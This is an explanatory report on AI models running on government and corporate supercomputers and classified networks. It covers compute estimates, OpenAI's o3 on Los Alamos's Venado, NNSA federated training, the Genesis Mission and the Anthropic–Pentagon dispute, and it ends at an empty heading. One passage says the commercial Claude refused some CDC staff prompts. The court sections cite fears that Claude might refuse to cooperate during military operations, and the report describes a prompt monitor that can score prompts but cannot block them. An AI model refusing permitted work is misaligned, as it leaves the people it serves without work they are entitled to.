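# AI on undisclosed government and corporate supercomputers: what is known and how secrecy affects oversight

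## Training compute, clusters and the kinds of secrecy

A cluster is a large number of computer chips networked so they can work on one task, and a supercomputer is one kind of cluster. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers use clusters of tens of thousands of chips to build their most capable models. Companies own most of the largest clusters and treat much of what happens on them as a trade secret. Governments own others and reserve some for classified work. As a result, legislators, regulators and the public know a lot about AI on some large clusters and very little about AI on others.

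The problem is fairly new. As late as June 2023, the most powerful known machine suited to AI belonged to a government. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which is based on a dataset of about 500 such machines, identifies it as Frontier, at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with nearly fourteen times Frontier's performance. Meanwhile, frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) have moved onto classified networks, which carry secret government information and have no connection to the public internet. OpenAI's models, for example, run on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. An overseer may therefore learn little from a company about the cluster it used to train a model, and nothing from an agency about how it then uses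 the model.

### Training a model and running it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, chips run the function on a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next token (a fragment of a word) with the actual token, and adjust each parameter slightly to improve later predictions. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has that file can copy it to another machine and run the model there. Running a trained model is called inference.

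Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide by a research group that tracks AI trends, puts one pass of a token through a model at roughly two FLOP per parameter. Inference needs only this pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about four more FLOP, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

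Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Its training compute, the total number of FLOP used to train it, comes to 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the finished model takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, some thirty billion times less. (Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token. For those, Epoch AI counts only the active part.)

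Inference requires at least enough chip memory to hold the model's weights. The weights of this hypothetical model take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three H100s could hold the model. A standard server has eight. Training the same model in three months would take about 2,000 H100s.

Companies still need a great deal of hardware for inference, because they run many copies at once for millions of users. Pilz and colleagues give this as one reason why large technology firms build dozens of AI supercomputers while governments build a few. An agency with several thousand users needs far less hardware, and can copy the weights of a commercially trained model onto a modest number of servers inside a closed network. Finding a frontier model on a classified network is therefore no evidence that anyone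 trained one in secret, and secret use could be extensive even without a giant secret cluster.

### The compute formula

Researchers count training compute because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes, models trained with more of it tend to perform better and to have more advanced capabilities. When a developer does not report the total, outsiders can estimate it from the hardware, by a method that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues reduce to one line:

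training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

FLOP/s is the number of operations performed each second. For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes a mode called sparsity, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without it the speed halves, to about 989 trillion. Real training runs fall well short of even this peak, since chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts the usual share for large runs at 30 to 50 percent, and Pilz and colleagues assume 40 percent. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. For one H100, then:

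1 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 30 percent the answer would be 2.3 × 10^21, and at 50 percent 3.8 × 10^21. The formula also gives the cluster size needed to train a model. For example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. Analysts often state the capacity of mixed or unfamiliar hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. The conversion depends on the number format chosen for the comparison, and Pilz and colleagues warn that the unit has no standard definition.

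Only one of the four quantities, the chip's peak speed, is normally on a public datasheet. A company or agency can keep the other three secret, and the estimate becomes much less accurate when it does. Epoch AI expects its figures to be within a factor of three of the truth when the developer has reported the details. When training time and hardware are guesses, the margin widens to a factor of about 31 in either direction, so the top of the range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. Its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is based on secondhand reports.

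The size of a cluster limits what its owner could have trained there in a given time, but the actual training run may have been far smaller. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned machines between 2019 and 2025 had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required.

When a model's hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can fall back on estimating its training compute from its test scores. It plots other models' scores against their known training compute, then reads off the compute that would match the scores of the model being estimated. This method requires test scores, and nobody outside the government can test a model that exists only on a classified network.

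### Scientific supercomputers and commercial AI clusters

News reports often give the speed of both older government supercomputers and new commercial clusters in "exaflops" (10^18 FLOP/s), but the figures are frequently not comparable because the machines work with numbers of different precision. A physicist who simulates an explosion or the climate usually wants 64 bits for each number, since rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI training can use 16 or 8 bits, and inference sometimes needs only 4. The same chip can do arithmetic much faster with shorter numbers. NVIDIA rates the H100 at no more than 67 trillion FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed.

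Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge, shows how much a supercomputer's reported speed depends on numerical precision. It reaches 0.317 exaflops in 64-bit scientific work, 20 exaflops in 8-bit AI training and 40 exaflops in 4-bit inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. Each figure describes Lux fairly, but comparing its 4-bit figure with another machine's 64-bit score would be worthless.

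Summit and Sierra, Department of Energy machines that were among the largest in 2019, served many scientific fields, while the commercial clusters that overtook them train models and serve customers. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The true shift may be larger, because governments publish more about their machines and the dataset probably covers them better. Differences in spending explain much of the shift. The hardware of Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with $600 million each for Frontier and for El Capitan, the largest known public machine.

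A government could still carry out large training runs. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had about 22 percent of the performance of Colossus in March 2025. If the laboratory used the whole machine for training for 90 days and achieved 40 percent of its peak performance, the formula would give about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. This is an estimate of capacity, and it assumes that AI training software would run as efficiently there as on a commercial cluster.

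### What the Top500 list leaves out

The Top500 is the best-known public register of large computers. Its organizers have published this ranking of 500 machines since 1993 and now update it every June and November. They rank them by a single test, Linpack, which measures how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The Top500's *About* page acknowledges that critics have objected to this choice from the start.

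Linpack scores can be badly misleading about AI performance. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar scores, yet Pilz and colleagues calculate that Eagle, which contains H100s, is nearly seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers. The current leader, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen called LineShine, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of El Capitan's 1.809. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that on a test that allows lower precision, El Capitan scored 16.7 exaflops and LineShine, which has no chips specialized for low-precision work, came fourth with 7.92.

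The larger gap arises because a machine is listed only if its owner chooses to run the test and submits the result to TOP500 by a deadline. Pilz and colleagues see little reason for a cloud company to do so, since the test takes machine time and engineers away from paying work and a published score would help competitors. Some companies prefer to announce a cluster in a promotional blog post while staying vague about how many others they have. Chinese owners stopped submitting new systems in 2022, and Pilz and colleagues presume they did so to reduce scrutiny and avoid US sanctions. LineShine has since appeared on the list, but TOP500 (2026) recorded no other big Chinese system in the November 2026 edition.

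That edition had only 27 new machines, the fewest ever, during the industry's largest construction boom. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* quotes the organizers as explaining that growth has moved to AI data centers, and that five large US cloud and internet companies held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, most new hardware never appears in the ranking.

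Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, news and existing lists, and estimated that they had found 10 to 20 percent of global AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. Epoch AI now works from satellite images and building permits. On its *AI data centers* page, it estimated in September 2026 that its register covered 44 percent of global AI compute, across 86 sites. The two efforts count somewhat different things, so the increase is only a rough measure of progress.

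### Hidden existence, hidden use and missing documentation

Not all of that missing compute is secret. People who write about "secret supercomputers" tend to conflate three situations that require different evidence.

*Hidden existence* means that the owner keeps outsiders from learning that the machine exists. An example would be a cluster that an intelligence agency had built on an unacknowledged site. The example is hypothetical because a confirmed case would no longer be hidden. Absence from the TOP500 ranking does not show that anyone concealed a machine, because the list is voluntary and a machine can be missing for many reasons. This applies to LineShine, which TOP500 described as "previously unlisted" when it appeared at the top of the ranking.

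*Hidden use* means keeping the work of a publicly known machine secret. For El Capitan, TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) ranking lists the maker, the 11,340,000 processor cores, the speed and the owner, which is the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The calculations it performs for the weapons program are not public. SlashGear's *The Top Supercomputer In The World Is Also The Largest* indicates that El Capitan also does open science, so one machine can have both public and secret workloads. Companies hide use too. For example, a firm may show reporters around a data center but decline to say which model it is training there.

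*Missing documentation* means that nobody has published the facts, whether or not anyone wished to conceal them. Pilz and colleagues captured about half of Meta's AI supercomputer performance and none of Apple's. These figures reflect how much each company had published and are not evidence for or against hidden sites. Much of the capacity absent from public datasets is probably missing for the same reason. The category has no sharp boundary, though, because a company that stays vague about its clusters to keep rivals guessing is acting more deliberately than one that simply fails to publish.

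These kinds of secrecy call for different remedies. Researchers can use permits and satellite images to fill in missing documentation, and might find a hidden site this way. But photographs of a building don't show which model runs inside it, so an outsider needs records, a witness or a right of inspection to find out. Model weights add a further difficulty because a company can document its training cluster thoroughly and then copy the finished model to a government network. In that case, the machine and the model are both public knowledge, and only the use is secret.

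## Frontier models on the supercomputers of the US nuclear weapons laboratories

The best-documented case of a well-known model in secret use is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Since 2025 the laboratory has run a commercial OpenAI model on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore in California and Sandia in Albuquerque, share the machine. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the US nuclear arsenal.

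### How an OpenAI model reached Venado

Los Alamos intended to use Venado for classified work before it made any agreement with OpenAI. In 2024, staff presented the new machine to reporters as a tool for both public and classified research, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024). The laboratory was already working with OpenAI by then. A timeline from OpenAI begins in July 2024 with a joint project on the safe use of AI in the biosciences. That October, Los Alamos published a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers).

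The agreement came on January 30, 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest "o-series" reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network, where researchers from the three laboratories would share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) names Microsoft as a partner in the deployment and describes the model to be deployed as "o1 or another o-series model."

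Most of the uses on OpenAI's list were civilian, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. The company also agreed to support the laboratories' nuclear security program, which it described as work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and to secure nuclear materials and weapons. It promised a selective review of use cases for this work and said OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety.

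Los Alamos keeps its supercomputers off the wider internet, so OpenAI could not send the model weights online. The fullest account of the delivery is Joshua Keating's April 2026 feature for Vox, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Keating wrote that OpenAI staff arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a newer o-series model. He visited the laboratory in January 2026, eight months later, and gives no source for the briefcase account. Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI described the delivery in its announcements. The story is plausible, since even a model with hundreds of billions of parameters fits on a few portable drives, but it is secondhand.

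The date of the network move is also slightly uncertain. According to Vox, the laboratory moved Venado to the secure network in August 2025, after scientists had used the model for a wide range of research. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 after moving to a classified network "earlier this year." NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text on the same day but replaced "o3" with "o-series." According to both releases, one of OpenAI's reasoning models was in classified use by the end of August. The only public sources for the exact model are the laboratory's announcement and Keating's report.

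Los Alamos named the aging of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats as two areas of work for the machine. Vox reports that scientists use the model from their desktop computers, typing questions much as the public does with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Keating that demand was immediately overwhelming and that people came to depend on the tool faster than he had expected. Officials did not let Keating question the model himself.

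Venado also simulates how weapons behave under stress. Those simulations are physics calculations, which the laboratories have run on computers since the 1940s, and they do not require a language model. Keating also writes that the records of more than 1,000 past nuclear tests are now training data for AI. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI has announced any retraining of o3 on those records. The laboratories have a separate project to train a model on their own data.

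### One model trained at three laboratories

Commercial models often answer questions about NNSA's work poorly. In Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the training project at Sandia, explains that the models' developers never had access to the laboratories' specialized data. The three laboratories cannot easily share their records, even with one another, so they cannot simply solve this problem by pooling the records and training one model on all of them.

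The three laboratories chose a method called federated learning. Each laboratory starts with an identical copy of a model and trains it on its own data and computers, so the weights come to differ between sites. The laboratories then exchange the new weights, and software averages them into a single model. If one weight ends a round of training at 0.2 at Sandia, 0.3 at Los Alamos and 0.7 at Livermore, a simple average gives it a value of 0.4 in the shared model. Every laboratory begins the next round from the averaged model. The data stay at each site, and a memorandum of understanding among the three laboratories governs the transfer of weights.

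Sandia Lab News announced a working prototype in December 2025. It is called Chandler, after an Arizona city that its makers treat as a symbolic midpoint between the laboratories. The prototype is intended for nuclear deterrence work, and Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes the goal as shortening a weapons modernization cycle that now takes more than a decade. Si Hammond, an NNSA program director, said the agency will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets.

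The prototype is much more modest than that goal. According to *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson 2026), the team further trained existing models from Meta's Llama 3 family, whose weights anyone can download, rather than building a language model from scratch. To compare methods, the team used about 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers, split into three parts as if each laboratory owned one. It then timed the training in three ways.

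| Llama model | All the data at one site | Sandia's third only | Federated across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion parameters | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion parameters | 38 hours | 12 hours | unfinished |

The largest model took less time than the middle one because the team trained it on 64 chips instead of four. The federated runs finished sooner than training at one site because the sites worked at the same time. They took longer than training on a third of the data would have, partly because their times include exchanging weights and, in some cases, waiting in a machine's queue.

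These results show that the laboratories can produce one model by passing weights between machines with NVIDIA and AMD chips, but they do not establish that this model is as good as one trained on pooled data. The team chose the public papers so it could make that comparison, but Carlson reports times and no test scores for it. The federated run of the largest model was still in progress in August 2026. Sandia's initial set of real laboratory data was about 150 million tokens, less than a tenth of the public set. Neither Sandia account states that the prototype trained on classified material.

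A laboratory that shares its model weights may also reveal some of its secret data, because language models can reproduce passages from their training text. According to Sandia Lab News, one remaining problem is ensuring that the model does not memorize or replicate what it learned from each site.

The runs were also very small by commercial standards. The team trained on the 2 billion tokens twice, so the 70-billion-parameter model required about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP (6 FLOP per parameter per token × 7 × 10^10 parameters × 4 × 10^9 tokens). A single H100 could perform that much computation in about seven weeks.

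### The Genesis Mission

Much of this work has been part of a larger program, the Genesis Mission, since November 2025. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to combine federal scientific data, the computers of its 17 national laboratories and the products of AI companies into one research platform. The order calls for computing that can support "large-scale model training, simulation, and inference," as quoted in supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood's notes on the program.

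The plan covers classified work from the start. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, promises a system for "open, restricted, and classified environments." The department intends to host frontier-scale models for scientists across the laboratories and wants a way to train its own scientific models with several hundred billion to a trillion parameters. According to the department's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the department will build AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) on the best reasoning models from US companies, and will tune some frontier models for its own needs and those of NNSA.

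Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) proposes using experimental data, including data from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class" models for defense and research. The document is a bid for sustained investment and gives no date, budget or computing requirement for such a model.

Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that seven of the 26 research challenges the Department of Energy published for Genesis concern weapons and national security. In one, AI would search decades of records from classified experiments and weapons tests. Others involve using it to trace the origin of radioactive material or to speed the handoff from weapon design to production. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told the magazine that nobody is proposing to let AI decide whether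 to launch nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, Livermore and the department's headquarters did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

NNSA does publicize some results. In June 2026, it announced Aires Tide, a proof-of-concept flight test vehicle, and credited AI, supercomputing and 3D printing with greatly shortening the path from design to flight (NNSA, 2026). By July, Los Alamos and Sandia were set to lead 13 Genesis projects in areas including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*).

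It is unclear how much new computing Genesis will pay for. Horwath puts the program at $5 billion, while Keating puts it at $320 million. Lockwood argues that the $320 million, which the department announced in December 2025, included programs older than Genesis. His understanding is that a further $293 million in March 2026 came out of other offices' research budgets. If he is right, the announcements overstate the growth in the laboratories' capacity.

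### The classified cloud and the planned machines

On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the opening of a classified cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers secret information about nuclear weapons. NNSA calls it the first cloud with agency-wide authorization to process such data. It connects NNSA's laboratories and production plants and will host the agency's first Genesis workloads. The announcement does not give the number of AI chips or name any AI models. This kind of system will be harder for outsiders to track than a supercomputer, because a cloud operator can add servers without renaming the system or submitting it to a public ranking.

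Los Alamos is also due to receive two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) said that Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, that a first server would arrive for testing that summer, and that it expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Three months earlier, Vox had reported that both machines would debut in the summer of 2026. Either the schedule has been delayed or the earlier date referred to the first test hardware.

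Equinox and Solstice are planned for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, which does civilian science and is not a weapons laboratory. According to Lockwood, Equinox will have about 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and Solstice will be a Blackwell system from the cloud company Oracle. When NVIDIA announced Solstice in October 2025, it gave a planned size of 100,000 chips. Lockwood's notes, which he updated after March 2026, list both machines as future deployments. The notes are weak evidence of the current status because they also list Lux, which is already running at Oak Ridge, as a future machine.

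### What the laboratories' machines could train

Venado contains 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper Superchips, each of which joins an ordinary processor to an AI chip of the same design as the H100. (Vox's figure of 3,480 superchips includes 920 that have only ordinary processors and would add little to AI training.) At the rate worked out earlier (3.1 × 10^21 FLOP per H100 in 90 days, at 40 percent of peak), the whole of Venado would perform:

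2,560 × (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Vox puts Venado's speed at about 10 exaflops, which might suggest a total four times higher. That is roughly 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s per AI chip, compared with 989 × 10^12 in the formula. The difference would make sense if the higher figure is for 8-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, since each roughly doubles the advertised speed.

Livermore's El Capitan is much larger, with about 44,500 of AMD's MI300A chips. This is consistent with the public ranking, which lists 11,340,000 cores. Each chip has 252 cores of various kinds, so the listing implies 45,000 chips. AMD rates the chip at about 980 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, almost the same as the H100. The chip count gives the same 90-day total as the earlier estimate, about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

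Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. This is one of the largest published estimates for a commercial model, and companies may have used more since then.

| Machine | AI chips | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 | 7.9 × 10^24 | nearly 16 years |
| El Capitan | about 44,500 | 1.4 × 10^26 | about 11 months |

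Both totals are probably too high. In the tests Carlson describes, each MI300A trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 638 tokens per second, and each H100 at 391. At six FLOP per parameter per token, those speeds are about 27 percent of the AMD chip's 16-bit peak and 17 percent of NVIDIA's. Engineers could probably improve on them, because the tests used only 16 servers at a time and software still under development. But if El Capitan ran at 27 percent of its peak, the same training run would take about 16 months, and the laboratory would have to set aside the weapons simulations for which NNSA bought the machine.

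Whether a training run is feasible depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Training a model with the trillion parameters that the Genesis plan mentions on 10 trillion tokens would require 6 × 10^25 FLOP if the model used all its parameters for every token. That is within El Capitan's 90-day limit but would occupy Venado for almost two years. Further training of an existing model on a few billion tokens, as in the federated project, needs far less compute than either machine can supply.

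Running a finished model is easier still. Three H100s could hold the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model described earlier, so Venado could run about 850 copies of it at once. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but Venado could run dozens of copies of even a model ten times the size of the hypothetical one. Venado is therefore large enough to run a frontier model for three laboratories, but far too small to have trained a leading one in any reasonable time. El Capitan could have come closer, but there is no public evidence that Livermore has tried to train one.

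If Oracle installs all 100,000 of Solstice's chips and each is about twice as fast as an H100, the machine could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The Department of Energy would then have a single machine that could train a model on the scale of Grok 4, although it would be at a civilian laboratory.

### What the announcements leave out

The last model publicly known to run on Venado is o3. In its August 2026 fact sheet, Los Alamos National Laboratory still describes Venado as a leading asset but names no model. Upgrading the model would require another delivery of weights, but the laboratory could do it without visibly changing the machine. On the open side of Genesis, by contrast, Argonne tells researchers which models it offers. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) lists Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS among them.

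The announcements describe tasks only in broad terms. "Plutonium aging" could mean using the model to summarize old reports, or to write code for a simulation on which a decision about the stockpile depends. An error would matter much more in the second case. Los Alamos has not published the number of users or queries, or said how its scientists check the model's answers.

OpenAI's two promised safeguards are similarly vague. The company did not say who makes the final decision when its reviewers object to a use, or whether its cleared researchers can see what users ask once the weights are inside a closed network. Neither party explained how the model handles questions about weapons. Weapons scientists may have a legitimate need for help with nuclear weapon design that a public chatbot should refuse to give, so OpenAI may have had to relax the model's refusals for Los Alamos.

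For Genesis as a whole, the Department of Energy promises open benchmarks that test models for robustness, scientific validity and safety. It will also keep a model card for each model in a secure repository. Developers use these short documents to record a model's purpose and limits. The department has not said whether the public will see any of the cards.

None of the announcements about Venado mentions an incident, such as a harmful error, misuse of the model or a leak of its weights. There may have been none, but the laboratory could classify a report of a failure that involved weapons data, so the lack of public reports does not rule one out.

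## AI on military and intelligence networks

Los Alamos owns the machine that runs its OpenAI model. Elsewhere in the military and the intelligence agencies, commercial AI often arrives through a chain of companies, in which one trains the model, another runs the servers and a third supplies the user's software. Much of the public evidence about this chain comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed against the Pentagon in March 2026.

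### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

The model first needs servers in a building that the government has accredited for secret work, such as a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a sealed space where staff store and analyze classified intelligence. A large cloud company can also build a classified "region," a group of data centers that serves only classified networks. The developer needs its own security clearance to support classified projects. Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

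The developer then hands over a copy of the model, sometimes a special version such as Anthropic's Claude Gov. The choice of version can affect an agency's work. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts.

The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The approved copy stays fixed, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change the model, the company has to train a replacement, which also goes through testing.

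Users usually access the model through another firm's product, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and helps commanders find targets.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the company cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore relies only on the customer's contractual promise to follow its usage policy. If someone broke the policy, the company would probably find out only from a person with access to the system.

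Approval for classified networks reportedly used to take 18 months or more and now takes less than three. (Anthropic's 18 months of vetting were for its company clearance, a separate process.) The reported figures do not show where the Pentagon saved the time. Cutting duplicate paperwork would do little harm, but shorter tests would leave the department knowing less about the models it runs.

The process may change again. On October 27, 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will examine whether one security authorization could serve several military departments and intelligence organizations. The study was due to begin by November 26 and may last a year.

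### From the first deployments to eight agreements

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. That year, Microsoft set up a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection. Claude Gov became available in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

By July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office could have paid at most $800 million under these agreements, and may have spent less.

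On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Reflection, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's label for secret computing environments, and Impact Level 7, its label for the most highly classified ones. Some of the companies develop models, while others mainly supply chips or data centers, so the number of agreements does not show how many models are in use. The Pentagon described the purposes broadly, as better situational understanding, faster synthesis of data and support for decisions.

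News reports sometimes confuse these classified services with GenAI.mil, an unclassified Pentagon portal that had more than 1.3 million users within five months of its launch in December 2025. The portal began with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, all three are approved for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. The portal's user count therefore doesn't show how many people use AI on the secret networks, and no comparable count for those networks appears to be public.

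### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic's policy for the military already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to give up most of the remaining limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

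Anthropic gave a different reason for each exclusion. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would offer little protection. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

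The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack would be unlikely to have time for such a call. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, denied that the department was interested in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

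If Parnell's denial is accurate, the two sides disagreed more about who should set limits on Claude's use than about what the military should do with it. Neither side gave way. The Pentagon objected to a private company restricting an elected government's lawful decisions, while Anthropic did not want its protection to depend on how the government read the law.

On January 9, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk," a legal label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products,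 with up to six months for a transition, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The order also reached the nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, which told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. Yet on March 4, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here."

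### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each had to be challenged in a different court.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court's view of the Pentagon's motive | Punishing public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
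| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Upheld, 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

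The appeals court in Washington had already refused to suspend the other designation in April. In an order quoted by Reason (2026), it wrote that a suspension would make the military prolong dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a conflict. In September the majority ruled that the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable to fear loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, requires malicious intent.

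The evidence favors Anthropic on the question of control after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov once the military had it. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates. That concern is harder to dismiss, since training does affect what a model refuses to do, but the examples given for it were weak. The CDC refusals came from the commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

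The unpredictability argument also applies to Anthropic's competitors, because the models that replaced Claude are also large neural networks whose developers decide how to train them. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

For now, each ruling applies to its own designation. The California injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts under the second law, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was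 still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The replacement of Claude

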